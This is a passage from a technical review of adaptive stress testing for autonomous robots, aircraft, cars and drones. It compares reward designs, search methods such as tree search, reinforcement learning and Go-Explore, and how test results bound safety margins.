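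Lee and colleagues deal with unavoidable failures differently, by running two simulators in parallel, one with the system under test and one with a baseline such as the previous version of the software. The adversary gains reward if the system under test fails and loses reward if the baseline fails, so a collision that neither version can avoid earns no net reward. The method doesn't require a theory of responsibility, and it suits a team that wants to know what an update has made worse. However, it cannot find flaws that both versions share, because the reward and penalty for those failures also cancel out.

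### How much the designer's assumptions decide

Each of these repairs replaces a general aim with somebody's judgement about which failures matter. Corso and colleagues acknowledge this for RSS, and warn that engineers must choose its parameters carefully because those parameters affect which failures the adversary finds. They required braking of at least 0.7 times the acceleration due to gravity, and set the response time to zero because their simulated car has no built-in delay.

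The braking parameter can determine whether the adversary is rewarded for a collision. For example, a car is driving at 11.1 m/s when a pedestrian steps out 10 m ahead. The car brakes at 0.5g and needs 12.6 m to stop, so it hits the pedestrian. Braking at 0.7g would have stopped it in 9.0 m. If the rules require 0.7g, the car is responsible and the adversary earns its reward. If they require only 0.35g, the car has behaved properly and the collision does not count as a failure.

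Rules can also be applied to the wrong moment. Suppose the warehouse robot passes the end of a rack at 1.5 m/s and a person steps out 1 m ahead. The robot brakes as hard and as early as it can, but it needs 1.575 m to stop. It did everything right after the person appeared. Its mistake was driving so fast past a blind corner, and a reward that excludes "unavoidable" collisions would hide that mistake. The exclusions in the factory study carry a similar risk. Huck and colleagues did not count collisions in which the worker runs into the moving robot from behind, but a robot that brakes sharply in front of somebody may be partly at fault.

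In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured how much the verdict depends on the rules. They trained an adversarial car to collide with a simulated self-driving car in city traffic. They then replayed each collision, keeping the adversary's path the same but replacing the self-driving car with a reference driver. If the reference driver avoided the collision, they held the self-driving car responsible.

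They used three reference drivers to judge responsibility. The self-driving car was responsible for 88.7 per cent of the collisions according to a model from a United Nations regulation, 79.7 per cent according to a Japanese model and 97.1 per cent according to RSS. All three reference drivers could have avoided 73.8 per cent of the collisions, and none could have avoided 2.2 per cent. For the remaining 24 per cent, whether the car was responsible depends on the model used.

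The three models agree too often on some questions because each assumes a driver who avoids collisions only by braking. At roundabouts, the share attributed under the United Nations model fell to 57.5 per cent. Xiao and colleagues explain that a driver who can only brake has fewer ways to avoid a collision when cars approach from the side. A driver who steered might have avoided some of the collisions classed as unavoidable under all three models.

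The replay itself may err in the other direction, making some collisions look avoidable only because the adversary no longer reacts. The adversary chose its path in response to the self-driving car, and would probably have moved differently against the reference driver. Lee and colleagues' parallel simulators partly avoid this problem because the disturbances in each simulator can respond to the behaviour of the system it contains.

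The dissimilarity term also rests on the assumption that failures differ if the paths differ. In the warehouse, a bias and a late scan send the robot along nearly the same straight line into the same person, so the adversary would get almost no reward for finding the second fault after the first. It would get more for repeating the first fault in another aisle. Comparing the disturbances, or the unsafe control actions they cause, would match the engineers' interest more closely. Huck and colleagues' collision types have the same weakness, because they describe the impact and not its cause.

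Even simple rewards rest on assumptions. Using plain distance assumes that closeness is dangerous, and using the likelihood term assumes a distribution. When engineers add nothing else, the search can also produce the same failure repeatedly, as Corso and colleagues' 25 identical failures show. Engineers can, however, choose whether to build a judgement into the reward or apply it afterwards. Xiao and colleagues' published reward formula contains only terms for approaching and hitting the other car, and the reference drivers judge the collisions afterwards. A reader who disagrees with one driver model can therefore apply another to the same collisions. If the judgement is part of the reward, the search may never produce the collisions that a different rule would have counted, and changing the rule means training the adversary again.

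Judging collisions after the search works only if the search finds some avoidable ones. Under the same United Nations model, the self-driving car was responsible for only 7.3 per cent of the collisions from one earlier generator, STRIVE. For the warehouse robot, engineers could first search with a broad definition of failure, such as any contact while the robot is moving, and store every collision. If the simulated person caused nearly all of them, the engineers could add a responsibility term and search again with two or three settings of its parameters. A collision that appears under only one setting deserves a closer look before anyone dismisses it.

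## How the adversary searches and learns

The adversary needs a method for using rewards to find better disturbances. The method affects how many simulated runs a test takes, and it determines whether engineers end up with one failing run or a policy that can cause the failure again under new conditions.

### One pass through the training loop

Suppose the adversary can interrupt the warehouse robot's lidar once per run, for 0.3 s. Training repeats the following loop thousands of times.

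1. The simulator resets the robot, the person and any commands still in transit to their starting state.
2. The adversary chooses a disturbance for the next time step. Here it decides whether to start the dropout now or wait.
3. The simulator applies the disturbance. The robot's unchanged software processes whatever reading it gets and sends a command, and the simulator moves the robot and the person forward by one step.
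4. The simulator reports whether a failure has occurred, how likely the disturbance was and, at the end of the run, how close the robot came to the person. The reward function turns these reports into a number.
5. When the run is over, the learning algorithm uses the rewards to change how the adversary will choose next time.

The methods differ mainly in the last step. Random testing skips that step, so its ten-thousandth run is no more likely to cause a collision than its first.

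### A dropout that has to start at the right moment

The controller commands braking when the person is 2.0 m away, and the robot can lose at most 0.283 s after that point before it hits the person. A dropout that starts $s$ seconds before the braking point leaves the controller without a reading for $0.3-s$ seconds after it. The dropout therefore causes a collision only if $s$ is less than 0.017 s, or one sixtieth of a second. If it starts any later than the braking point, the controller has already commanded braking. (This assumes that the lidar measures continuously and that the robot does not cancel a braking command.)

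In a 60-second run with one encounter, a dropout with a random start causes a collision about once in 3,600 runs. A tester would need about 10,800 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the collision.

An adversary that observes the distance can wait until the person is less than 2.025 m away and then start the dropout. This rule works whether the encounter comes after 12 seconds or 47. An adversary that has learned only a start time will fail if the person arrives earlier or later.

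The adversary still has to discover the rule. A near-miss reward helps because any dropout that starts in the last 0.3 s before the braking point delays the braking, and a random start falls in that window once in 200 runs. If the dropout starts $s$ seconds before the braking point, the robot stops $1.5s-0.025$ metres from the person. Starting 0.1 s early leaves 0.125 m and starting 0.05 s early leaves 0.05 m, so the adversary can learn to start later and later. If it starts slightly too late, the dropout has no effect and the robot stops at the full 0.425 m. The best start time is right next to a useless one, which is awkward for any method that adds random variation to its choices.

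The simulator's time step also affects whether the adversary finds the collision. If the adversary can act only every 0.1 s, it gets a chance to act within the window in about one encounter in six. When every run starts from the same position, those chances come at the same distances each time, so for most starting positions no amount of training would reveal the collision.

### Tree search through the random seed

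Monte Carlo tree search is the method behind the virtual humans in the six robot workplaces. At each fork of its tree, it picks the disturbance $x$ with the highest value of

$$Q(x)+c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n(x)}}.$$

Here $Q(x)$ is the average total reward from that point on in runs that continued with $x$, $N$ is the number of visits to the fork, and $n(x)$ is the number of times the search has chosen $x$ there. The second term is a bonus for disturbances with few trials, and the constant $c$ scales it.

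For example, suppose a fork has had 100 visits. One disturbance has an average reward of −40 over 60 trials, and another has −45 over 5. With $c=10$, their values are −37.2 and −35.4, so the search tries the second one next. With $c=1$, they are −39.7 and −44.0, so it tries the first.

The formula compares only disturbances that the search has already tried. If a disturbance can take any value, the search could pick a new one on every visit and never learn much about the old ones. Progressive widening prevents this by allowing only about $kN^{\alpha}$ different disturbances at a fork with $N$ visits. Lee and colleagues set $k$ to 0.5 and $\alpha$ to 0.85 in their aircraft tests. Over 2,000 runs, these settings allow about 320 disturbances at the first step, an average of about six runs each.

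Lee and colleagues also had to search without access to the state of the system under test. The US Federal Aviation Administration had supplied its prototype collision-avoidance system, ACAS X, as a compiled program that keeps hidden information between calls. Lee and colleagues therefore steered the simulation through its random seed, the starting value a computer uses to calculate "random" numbers. At each step, the search picks a seed, and the simulator uses it to draw a disturbance from the usual distribution. The same seed in the same situation always gives the same disturbance.

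The list of seeds so far can therefore represent the hidden state. To return to an earlier fork, the search resets the simulator and replays the seeds that led there. Besides reporting likelihood and failure as usual, the simulator only has to let the search set its seed. Most simulators can do this with few changes, but the replay works only if the simulation is exactly repeatable. Robot software that runs as several parallel processes may not be repeatable, because small differences in timing can change the order in which messages arrive.

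Seeds are also a crude control because consecutive seeds produce unrelated disturbances. If seed 4,000 produces a promising gust, the search can repeat that seed or draw a new one, but it cannot make the gust slightly stronger by moving to seed 4,001.

The search returns the list of seeds with the highest total reward. Engineers can replay the failing run from this list as often as they like, which helps them find the fault. But the list applies to only one starting situation. If they move the person by half a metre, the same seeds may no longer cause a failure, and they have to search again.

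### The aircraft tests

Adaptive stress testing began with ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system that tells pilots to climb, descend or hold their altitude when another aircraft gets too close. Lee and colleagues simulated encounters of up to 50 one-second steps. The search controlled how the pilots flew when they were not following an instruction. The pilots obeyed every instruction perfectly, after a delay of five seconds for the first and three seconds for any later one. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

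Lee and colleagues found the 18 near-collisions in 100 two-aircraft encounters by searching each encounter with 2,000 runs. They could not tell whether near-collisions were impossible in the other 82 encounters or the search had missed them. They also ran random sampling on the same laptop for the same computing time as tree search, and it found no near-collisions at any of the time limits they tried. Matching computing time is fair to random sampling because tree search spends part of its time on the tree and so completes fewer runs.

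With three aircraft, the search found near-collisions in 25 of 100 encounters, using 1,000 runs per encounter. In several of these, all three aircraft received the same instruction and closed in without gaining any vertical separation. The systems coordinate in pairs, and each aircraft had received conflicting messages from the other two. The search found this design flaw without being told where to look, and the developers already knew about it and were working on it.

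Lee and colleagues then used their parallel simulators to compare ACAS X with TCAS, the system it was to replace. They searched 2,700 encounters in each direction and kept the ten best runs from each.

| The system that failed while the other did not | Near-collisions | Encounters they came from |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS X | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS | 39 | 22 |

The last column is the better comparison because up to ten near-collisions can come from the same encounter and may be almost identical. Both columns are consistent with earlier random simulations, in which ACAS X was also safer. An American standards body accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS in September 2018.

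### Policy gradients

Deep reinforcement learning replaces the tree with a neural network. The network receives a description of the current situation and outputs an average disturbance, and the adversary draws its actual disturbance from a bell curve around that average. After a batch of runs, the algorithm adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ in proportion to

$$\sum_t A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t).$$

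The gradient term is the direction of weight change that makes disturbance $a_t$ more likely in state $s_t$. The advantage $A_t$ is how much better the run went for the adversary after that disturbance than the algorithm expected from that state. The update makes the disturbance more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose the network outputs an average lidar error of 0.05 m. If the adversary draws 0.07 m in one run and the robot stops closer to the person than expected, the update raises the average. The update also raises the average if the adversary draws 0.03 m in another run and the robot stops farther away than expected. One lucky batch could raise the average much too far, so common versions of the method, such as trust region policy optimisation, limit how much the policy can change in a single update.

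The simulator must let the adversary set the disturbance directly, and usually must also supply readings of the state. With those readings, the adversary can learn a policy that responds to what the robot does, such as the rule about starting a dropout at 2.025 m. To keep the simulator a black box, Koren and Kochenderfer gave their network only the starting conditions and its own earlier actions. Such a network can learn a good sequence of disturbances, but it cannot change that sequence when the robot brakes early.

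### Tree search and deep learning at a crosswalk

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* compares the two methods at the crosswalk, where the adversary again controls the pedestrians and the sensor errors. The car ignores pedestrians until they step into the road. In the first of three situations, one pedestrian starts 2 m from the centre of the car's lane. In the second, the pedestrian starts 4 m away, and walking straight on leads to a collision. In the third, there are two pedestrians, on opposite sides.

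| Situation | Simulator steps, tree search | Simulator steps, deep learning | Reward, tree search | Reward, deep learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 m away | 491 million | 0.8 million | −131 | −62 |
| One pedestrian, 4 m away | 1.85 million | 0.8 million | −38 | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | 1,610 million | 1 million | −161 | −52 |

A reward closer to zero means a more likely collision, so deep learning found the more likely one each time. The paper also claims that deep learning needed less than 1 per cent of the simulator steps. By its own figures, the share was that low in the first and third situations but 43 per cent in the second.

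The figures for tree search are also inflated. They are averages over 100 runs, multiplied by 100 "to have confidence in the results", while the figures for deep learning are not multiplied. If each run was a complete search, a single search would have taken about 4.9 million, 18,500 and 16 million steps in the three situations. Tree search would then have needed about 6 and 16 times as many steps as deep learning in the first and third situations, and deep learning about 43 times as many as tree search in the second. The comparison is still not quite equal, because the count for tree search stops at the first collision, before the method has settled on a solution.

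Tree search earned lower rewards partly because one seed sets every measurement error and every pedestrian's movement at once. The search could not reduce the errors to exactly zero, and many tiny errors added up to a large penalty. Without that penalty, its rewards would have been −71, −15 and −104, still worse than those for deep learning. The search also could not keep a good movement for one pedestrian while changing the other's. Part of deep learning's advantage therefore comes from controlling the disturbances directly and observing where the pedestrians were, and a closed simulator may not allow either.

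Only the second situation revealed an improvement the car's designers could make, which was to have the car watch for people approaching the kerb. In the other two, the pedestrian was to blame. The second was also the only situation in which tree search needed little computation.

### Go-Explore, for searches without a distance term

A near-miss reward requires a measure of how close the robot came to failing, and engineers do not have one for some failures. For such cases, Koren and Kochenderfer tried Go-Explore, a method that had set records on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which random play almost never earns points.

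Go-Explore keeps an archive of situations it has reached, along with the disturbances that led to each. It picks a situation from the archive, favouring those that it has rarely visited or that have led to high rewards, replays the disturbances to return to it, and then tries random disturbances from there. It adds any new situation to the archive, and if it finds a better or shorter sequence of disturbances leading to a known one, it replaces the old sequence. Go-Explore can therefore build on a partial success, which random testing would have to reach again by chance in each run.

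Koren and Kochenderfer labeled each situation with the step number and the latest disturbance, rounded, so they did not need the simulator's state. They compared three versions of the crosswalk, running 100 rounds of search for each method.

| Version | Deep learning | Tree search | Go-Explore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: 50 steps, with a distance term | Finds the likeliest collision | Finds a collision | Finds the least likely collision |
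| Medium: 50 steps, no distance term | Finds none | Finds the likelier collision | Finds a collision |
| Hard: 100 steps, no distance term | Finds none | Finds none | Finds a collision |

Each method appears to have run once per version, so the order within a row could partly be luck. The medium and hard versions simulate the same five seconds of traffic, in steps of 0.1 s and 0.05 s. The car and the pedestrian are the same in both, so tree search failed because of the simulator's step length. One likely reason is that random accelerations cancel out more when they change more often. Halving the step length makes the typical change in the pedestrian's speed after five seconds about 30 per cent smaller. Engineers who need short steps, as in the dropout example, could hold movements such as a person's acceleration constant over several steps.

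A second phase tries to make the failure found by the search more likely. The backwards algorithm trains a neural network from the last step of the failing run, then moves the starting point one step earlier and trains it again, repeating this until the network can cause the failure from the beginning of the run. Every failure became more likely in this phase, including those found by tree search and deep learning. However, the second phase used batches ten times as large as the first over the same number of rounds, so a longer search might have produced some of the improvement without the second phase.

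### Using people's knowledge of dangerous moments

Engineers often know roughly when a robot is at rish and can start the simulation near that point. If each run of the dropout test begins two seconds before the braking point, a randomly timed dropout causes the collision once in 120 runs instead of once in 3,600. This requires no learning. However, starting late misses failures whose causes begin earlier, and the robot may not be able to reach the chosen starting state in practice. Lee and colleagues found one near-collision for which they could not say how the aircraft would have reached their starting positions.

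The alternative is to keep the normal start and reward the adversary for reaching dangerous states. Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023) did this for a simulated self-driving car on a three-lane highway in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*. Their adversary directs the eight nearest vehicles, each of which can change lane to the left or right, accelerate, brake or carry on, so there are 5⁸ (about 390,000) combinations of actions per step. Because drivers react to one another, the probability of each combination is hard to estimate, so a reward based on likelihood does not suit the problem.

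People labelled states from simulated runs as dangerous or safe, and a neural network learned to predict their labels. The network also estimates its own uncertainty. Its danger score makes up most of the reward when that uncertainty is low; otherwise, the reward depends more on the distance to the car ahead. A tree search then looks for collisions.

Du and Driggs-Campbell also tried using the car's own controller to identify critical states, counting a state as critical if the controller's best action was much better than its average action. This definition includes states where the car is boxed in but keeping a safe distance, because every action except staying put would be bad. It misses states where the car will crash whatever it does, because all actions are then equally bad. Using this definition barely changed the results.

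The human labels had more effect. In one of two starting situations, the median share of unsafe states in the failing runs was 32 per cent, up from 21 per cent with a reward based on distance alone. Du and Driggs-Campbell measured this with the RSS driving rules, which played no part in the labelling, so the measurement is not circular. The collisions involve more unsafe driving, but the results do not show that the search reaches its first collision any sooner.

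### When learning is worth its cost

Training an adversary takes many simulated runs, and random testing may find a failure before training is done. The deep-learning adversary at the crosswalk needed 800,000 steps, which is at least 8,000 runs at a maximum of 100 steps each. Using that as a rough estimate of what training requires, learning finds the first failure sooner only if random testing would need more than 8,000 runs on average. Random testing would need an average of 3,600 runs to find the single dropout, so training is not worthwhile there. It probably is for the three lidar errors in the noise example, which cause one collision in 24,000 approaches. If the robot had a second, independent scanner and both had to drop out in the same window, random testing would need about 13 million runs, and learning would be the only realistic choice of the two.

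Many robots fail much more easily than that. In *EAST*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) injected faults into simulations of a two-armed robot doing six tasks, such as handing over a block or opening a microwave. The robot ran one of two learned controllers. The eight types of fault included a displaced object, a delayed command and an instruction with the objects swapped, so that "place the container on the plate" became "place the plate on the container". There were 74 possible combinations of task, controller and fault.

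Each strategy could run up to 600 tests. Three strategies do not learn. EAST spreads its tests systematically over the combinations and filters out unsuitable ones. The random strategy picks from the permitted faults, and the rule-based strategy always uses the first fault that applies, with a typical setting.

| Strategy | Valid tests | Safety failures | Failures per valid test | Distinct kinds of failure | Combinations tried |
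|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAST | 515 | 182 | 35.3% | 27 | 74 |
| Random | 546 | 197 | 36.1% | 39 | 59 to 63 |
| Rule-based | 600 | 248 | 41.3% | 8 | 12 |

The rule-based strategy found the most failures, but it mostly found the same eight repeatedly. Random testing found the most kinds of failure. The difference in failure rate between EAST and random testing is well within the margin of error, so EAST's main advantage is that it tries every combination. That matters to an engineer who has to show a safety assessor that no type of fault was left out.

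Tian and colleagues did not include a learned adversary. One in three random tests already produced a failure, so an adversary could hardly have found the first one faster. It might have found more likely or more severe failures, but a team whose robot fails this often already has enough to repair.

Choosing tests more carefully can also make random testing more efficient. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, point out that rewards give little guidance when the system under test is good. In a standard pole-balancing task, for example, every successful run earns the same reward. Their method places each new test as far as possible from the nearest earlier one and gives priority to settings that make the task harder, such as a higher starting speed. If earlier tests on a scale from 0 to 1 were at 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, the next two would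 be at 1 and then 0.5.

Lin and colleagues report that this reduces the testing needed by more than half compared with random testing. In the dropout example, spacing the start times evenly would by itself achieve about as much. Trying 3,600 evenly spaced start times, each once and in any order, takes 1,800 runs on average to find the collision, because no run repeats an earlier one. However, the method sets only the starting conditions, so it could vary the planned time of a dropout but could not trigger one when the person comes within 2.025 m.

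Fuzzing is a compromise between random testing and learning. It randomly alters earlier test inputs and keeps the promising variants to alter again. Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026) use *Gimitest*, a tool for testing learned controllers, to compare fuzzing with random testing and an evolutionary search on a simulated lunar lander. Each test starts by pushing the lander with a different force. Their fuzzer is MDPFuzz without the component that steers it towards unfamiliar behaviour.

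Fuzzing and the evolutionary search each found tight clusters of failures. Random testing gave a better picture of the overall weakness, which was that the lander often failed when pushed down and to the right. Gross and colleagues compare where the failures lie, so their example does not show which method needs the fewest runs. A search that keeps returning to failures it has already found may leave other conditions untested, as with Corso and colleagues' 25 identical failures.

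Engineers rarely know in advance how often their robot fails, but they can estimate this by first running as many random tests as one training session would require. If 8,000 random runs produce no failure, the failure rate under those disturbances is probably below one in 2,700, and training an adversary becomes a reasonable next step. But if the runs produce 50 failures, the engineers can start on repairs the same day.

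## What the tests show about safety margins

When a search ends, engineers have to decide what the failing runs, or the lack of them, imply about the robot's safety margin. "Margin" can refer to at least four quantities, and a test that measures one may leave the others unknown.

### Four measures of one robot

In the warehouse, suppose again that the lidar's bias and the extra delay of its scans vary independently around zero, with standard deviations of 0.1 m and 0.1 s. The robot hits the person if the bias plus 1.5 m/s times the delay is at least 0.425 m.

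| Measure | Value for the warehouse robot |
|---|---|
| Smallest disturbance that causes the collision | A bias of 0.13 m with a delay of 0.20 s, which is 2.36 standard deviations from normal |
| Likelihood of the most likely collision | 6 per cent of the likelihood of an undisturbed encounter |
| Total probability of a collision | About 0.9 per cent per encounter |
| Range tested without a collision | For example, a bias of up to 0.3 m or a delay of up to 0.2 s, one at a time |

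The smallest disturbance that causes a collision depends on how engineers weigh metres against seconds. If they measure the errors in standard deviations, it is the same pair of errors as in the most likely collision. If they measure them as fractions of the adversary's limits (0.3 m and 0.2 s), it is 0.21 m with 0.14 s, or 71 per cent of each limit. Anyone who quotes a margin for combined faults therefore has to state which scale they used.

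The total probability follows from the spread of the combined error, which is $\sqrt{0.1^2+(1.5\times 0.1)^2}\approx 0.18$ m:

$$P(\text{collision})=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{0.425}{0.18}\right)=\Phi(-2.36)\approx 0.9\%,$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below $z$. This works because a straight line separates collisions from safe stops. When the boundary is curved, engineers can replace it with a straight one at the nearest failure, an approximation known as the first-order reliability method.

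Two robots can have the same nearest failure but very different probabilities of collision, and an adversary that looks only for the most likely failure would give both the same result. For example, a robot with ten unrelated flaws, each with its nearest failure at 2.36 standard deviations, would collide in about 8.8 per cent of encounters.

The 0.9 per cent figure also includes collisions with errors outside the adversary's limits. Only about 0.3 per cent of encounters end in a collision with both errors inside those limits, and nearly all the other collisions involve delays longer than 0.2 s. If such delays cannot occur, 0.3 per cent is the right figure, but if they can, the limits set by the engineers prevent the adversary from producing about two thirds of the possible collisions.

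Changing the disturbance model changes the probability of failure even if the robot stays the same. If the standard deviations of both errors grow by half, the nearest failure is 1.57 standard deviations away and the probability rises from 0.9 to 5.8 per cent, although the collision still requires the same bias and delay. The probability also depends on how engineers treat negative delays, which are impossible but which a Gaussian distribution produces half the time. With the original spread, counting them as zero gives 0.9 per cent, while dropping the minus sign gives 1.8 per cent.

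The collision rate also depends on how long an error lasts. In the earlier noise example, independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 m caused a collision on one approach in 24,000. An error with the same standard deviation that stayed constant during each approach would cause a collision on about one in 740.

### A failure as an upper bound

Every failure the adversary finds puts an upper bound on the margin. Suppose it first finds the collision with both faults at their limits, 0.3 m and 0.2 s. This lies 3.6 standard deviations from normal, so the margin is at most 3.6. If the adversary then finds the collision at 0.2 m and 0.2 s, the bound drops to 2.8. The true margin is 2.36, but engineers with only these two results would not know how much further the bound could fall.

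Testers can often lower the bound without more learning by scaling down the disturbances in a failing run until the failure disappears. Scaling the disturbances in the first collision down to 71 per cent gives a bound of 2.55 standard deviations, which is still above 2.36 because scaling keeps the two faults in the same proportion.

Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) found in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* that a learned disturbance can contain a lot that the failure doesn't need. They tested a commercial self-driving truck's planning software in a simulation where a car cuts in ahead of the truck. At every time step, the adversary added an error to the truck's estimate of the car's position. They expected errors with a standard deviation of 1 m plus 2 per cent of the distance along the road, and a much smaller one across it.

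After 1,000 training runs, an adversary trained by adaptive stress testing caused a collision in about 95 per cent of 300 runs. It had to shift the car's perceived position to the left to cause a collision, but it first shifted the position to the right, which did not help. Warner and colleagues regard such unnecessary actions as a known weakness of reinforcement learning. The truck would also have crashed with a smaller disturbance than the one the adversary used, so that disturbance overstates the safety margin.

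They compared this adversary with diffusion-based failure sampling, which trains a generative model on the noise patterns that brought the truck closest to the car, draws new patterns from the model and repeats the process. This method caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, but the errors that led to them were far more likely. The log-likelihoods, summed over each run, averaged about −1,490 for its collisions and −2,870 for the adversary's. Even if differences in run length explain part of this gap, the adversary's typical collision would practically never happen under the assumed noise.

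The noise patterns that caused the nine collisions were each about as likely as ordinary random noise, but the overall probability of a collision was still low. Random noise caused no collisions in 2,000 runs. With an error at every time step, there are so many equally likely patterns that the few harmful ones hardly ever come up.

### What an unsuccessful search shows

A search that finds no failure does not prove any lower bound on the margin. For example, an adversary that can act only every 0.1 s may never time the 0.3 s lidar dropout well enough to cause a collision, even though it can trigger the dropout.

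To prove a lower bound, engineers need to know something about all the disturbances they have not tried. For the warehouse robot, the stopping-distance formula shows that no bias below 0.425 m causes a collision if nothing else goes wrong. *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook on testing autonomous systems by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, separates formal methods for working out which states a system can reach from methods that sample failures. Formal methods can prove that a failure is impossible, but Corso and colleagues note in their survey of black-box testing that such proofs are often difficult for large systems. Proving the same thing for a black box could take infinitely many samples.

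A robot that survives a large disturbance may still fail under a smaller one. For example, a controller that switches to a cautious mode when a sensor error is obvious may cope better with a large error than with a medium one. Timing also matters, since a dropout that starts slightly later may do no harm. For a constant bias in the warehouse, however, a robot that survives a large bias will also survive any smaller one.

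Random runs without a failure do support a statement about probability. If a robot fails with probability $p$ in each independent run, the chance of $N$ runs without a failure is $(1-p)^N$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest failure probability that is still compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/N}\approx\frac{3}{N}.$$

For the 2,000 random truck runs, this upper limit on the failure rate is 0.15 per cent, or a crash in about one of every 670 cut-ins. A truck that crashed that often would be unacceptable, so even 2,000 clean runs (more than 26 hours of simulation) are weak evidence about a system that has to be very safe. Corso and colleagues give a more general formula, Hoeffding's inequality, but its limit is much looser here, at 3 per cent for the same 2,000 runs.

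The same arithmetic makes it impractical to rely on road testing alone to show that a self-driving car is safe. *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) uses New York's taxis as a benchmark, with seven critical crashes in 941 million miles, or one every 134 million. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it is at least as safe, a self-driving fleet would have to drive about 400 million miles without such a crash. Even that figure assumes that the test miles are representative and that faults occur independently.

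This calculation requires independent runs with disturbances drawn from the conditions of normal use, so it does not apply to an adversary's runs. An adversary chooses its disturbances and bases each choice on earlier results. If it causes no collisions in 10,000 runs, engineers cannot conclude that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. The robot may be robust, or the adversary may have settled early on a useless strategy. Likewise, the truck adversary's success rate of 95 per cent is not an estimate of the crash rate in normal use.

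Engineers can learn more from a failed search if they first check what the search can find. They could plant a known flaw in a copy of the software and count how often the adversary finds it, much as Huck and colleagues did with their six workplaces. Suppose it finds planted flaws nine times out of ten, and the engineers think there is a 50 per cent chance that the real software has a flaw of this kind. A search that finds nothing then lowers that chance to about 9 per cent, but it gives no evidence about other kinds of flaw.

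### A drone in increasing wind

The drone study *RL-STPA* derives an operating limit from tests of this kind. The simulated drone, modelled on the small Crazyflie 2.0, had to deliver a package in a forest without coming within 0.25 m of an obstacle. The researchers trained its controller for 20 million time steps and divided the mission into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. They reported results for obstacle avoidance, in which the drone starts on one side of a tree and has to reach a target on the other.

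They then tested the controller at five wind levels. They report 20 runs each for no wind and medium wind (9 m/s), but don't give the number for the other three levels. Every success rate is a multiple of 5 per cent, which would fit 20 runs at each level, and the last two columns are based on that assumption.

| Wind | Success rate | Failures in 20 runs | Highest failure rate still compatible (95% confidence) |
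|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 100% | 0 | 14% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% | 0 | 14% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% | 1 | 22% |
| 9 m/s | 55% | 9 | 65% |
| 18 m/s | 40% | 12 | 78% |

*RL-STPA* concludes that the drone is safe to deploy in winds of up to 4.5 m/s, as long as the obstacles do not vary in size. The results support a weaker claim, that the drone does worse at 9 m/s than at 4.5 m/s. It failed nine times at the higher wind speed and once at the lower, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance. But its true failure rate at 4.5 m/s could still be more than one in five. Showing a rate below 1 per cent would have required 299 runs without a failure.

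The grid is also too coarse to locate the limit. The researchers tested nothing between 4.5 and 9 m/s, although wind force quadruples over that range. The success rate might fall steadily across the gap or drop suddenly at 5 m/s.

More seriously, the drone came too close to the tree even without wind. The study lists a violation of the minimum separation as hazard H-1, and its first safety constraint requires the drone to stay at least 0.25 m away. By that definition, the drone had no safety margin even in the easiest conditions. The operating limit makes sense only if engineers count failed flights and ignore this hazard. The researchers noticed the problem and planned to penalise close passes more heavily in later training.

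The sources conflict on this point. *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2025), an earlier slide presentation on the same project, reports that the drone kept its minimum separation when there was no wind. The slides also give the 55 per cent success rate for "heavy wind", but the later study uses that term for 18 m/s and reports a 40 per cent success rate at that speed. The slides may describe an earlier version of the controller, or one of the two accounts may contain a mistake. An engineer would need to see the recorded flight paths before using the 4.5 m/s limit.

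The researchers also tested the drone without wind in front of a cluster of three trees, where it succeeded in 90 per cent of runs and violated the minimum separation several times. They report no test with both the trees and wind. As with the warehouse robot's bias and delay, the combination might cause a drone to fail even if it handles each condition fairly well on its own.

The researchers chose the wind levels in advance, without using an adversary, and name adaptive selection of disturbances as future work. A learned adversary limited to 4.5 m/s could, for example, wait until the drone is beside the tree and then start a gust towards the trunk. This might cause a crash at a wind speed that appeared almost safe in the grid tests. Such a crash would lower the upper bound on the safety margin, but it would not show how often these gusts occur.

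### ROBOGATE's search for the boundary

Easy successes and certain failures reveal little about where the boundary between success and failure lies, so Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, ran some of the tests near that boundary. The robots were simulated arms that followed a fixed program to pick up an object and put it down elsewhere. A run counted as a failure if the arm missed or dropped the object, hit something, or took longer than 15 seconds.

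In the first stage, Kim tested two robot arms in 10,000 runs each, spread evenly over the possible settings. For the Franka Panda, an arm with a two-fingered gripper, Kim varied eight parameters, including the object's friction, mass and size and the error in the arm's joint positions. The arm succeeded in 33 per cent of these runs. Kim then divided the range of each continuous parameter into ten equal parts and kept the stretch where 30 to 70 per cent of runs succeeded. In the second stage, another 10,000 Franka runs used only settings from these narrower ranges, with extra runs for slippery, heavy objects.

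Only 31 per cent of the second-stage runs fell in the target zone, whereas Kim would have expected about 40 per cent from spreading runs evenly over the narrowed ranges. One reason may be that Kim chose the range for each parameter separately. If half the runs at a certain friction succeed, every run there could be about equally likely to succeed or fail. But it could also be that runs with light objects nearly always succeed and runs with heavy ones nearly always fail, in which case few of those runs are near the boundary.

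Kim measured the benefit by fitting a statistical model that predicts failures and calculating the chance that it gives a randomly chosen failure a higher risk than a randomly chosen success. That chance rose from 0.754 with the first stage alone to 0.780 with both. But the second figure comes from twice as many Franka runs, so the increase does not show that boundary runs are better than additional evenly spread runs. Kim lists the same 0.754 for 20,000 evenly spread runs, but describes only 10,000 such runs for this arm. A figure for boundary runs alone is an estimate.

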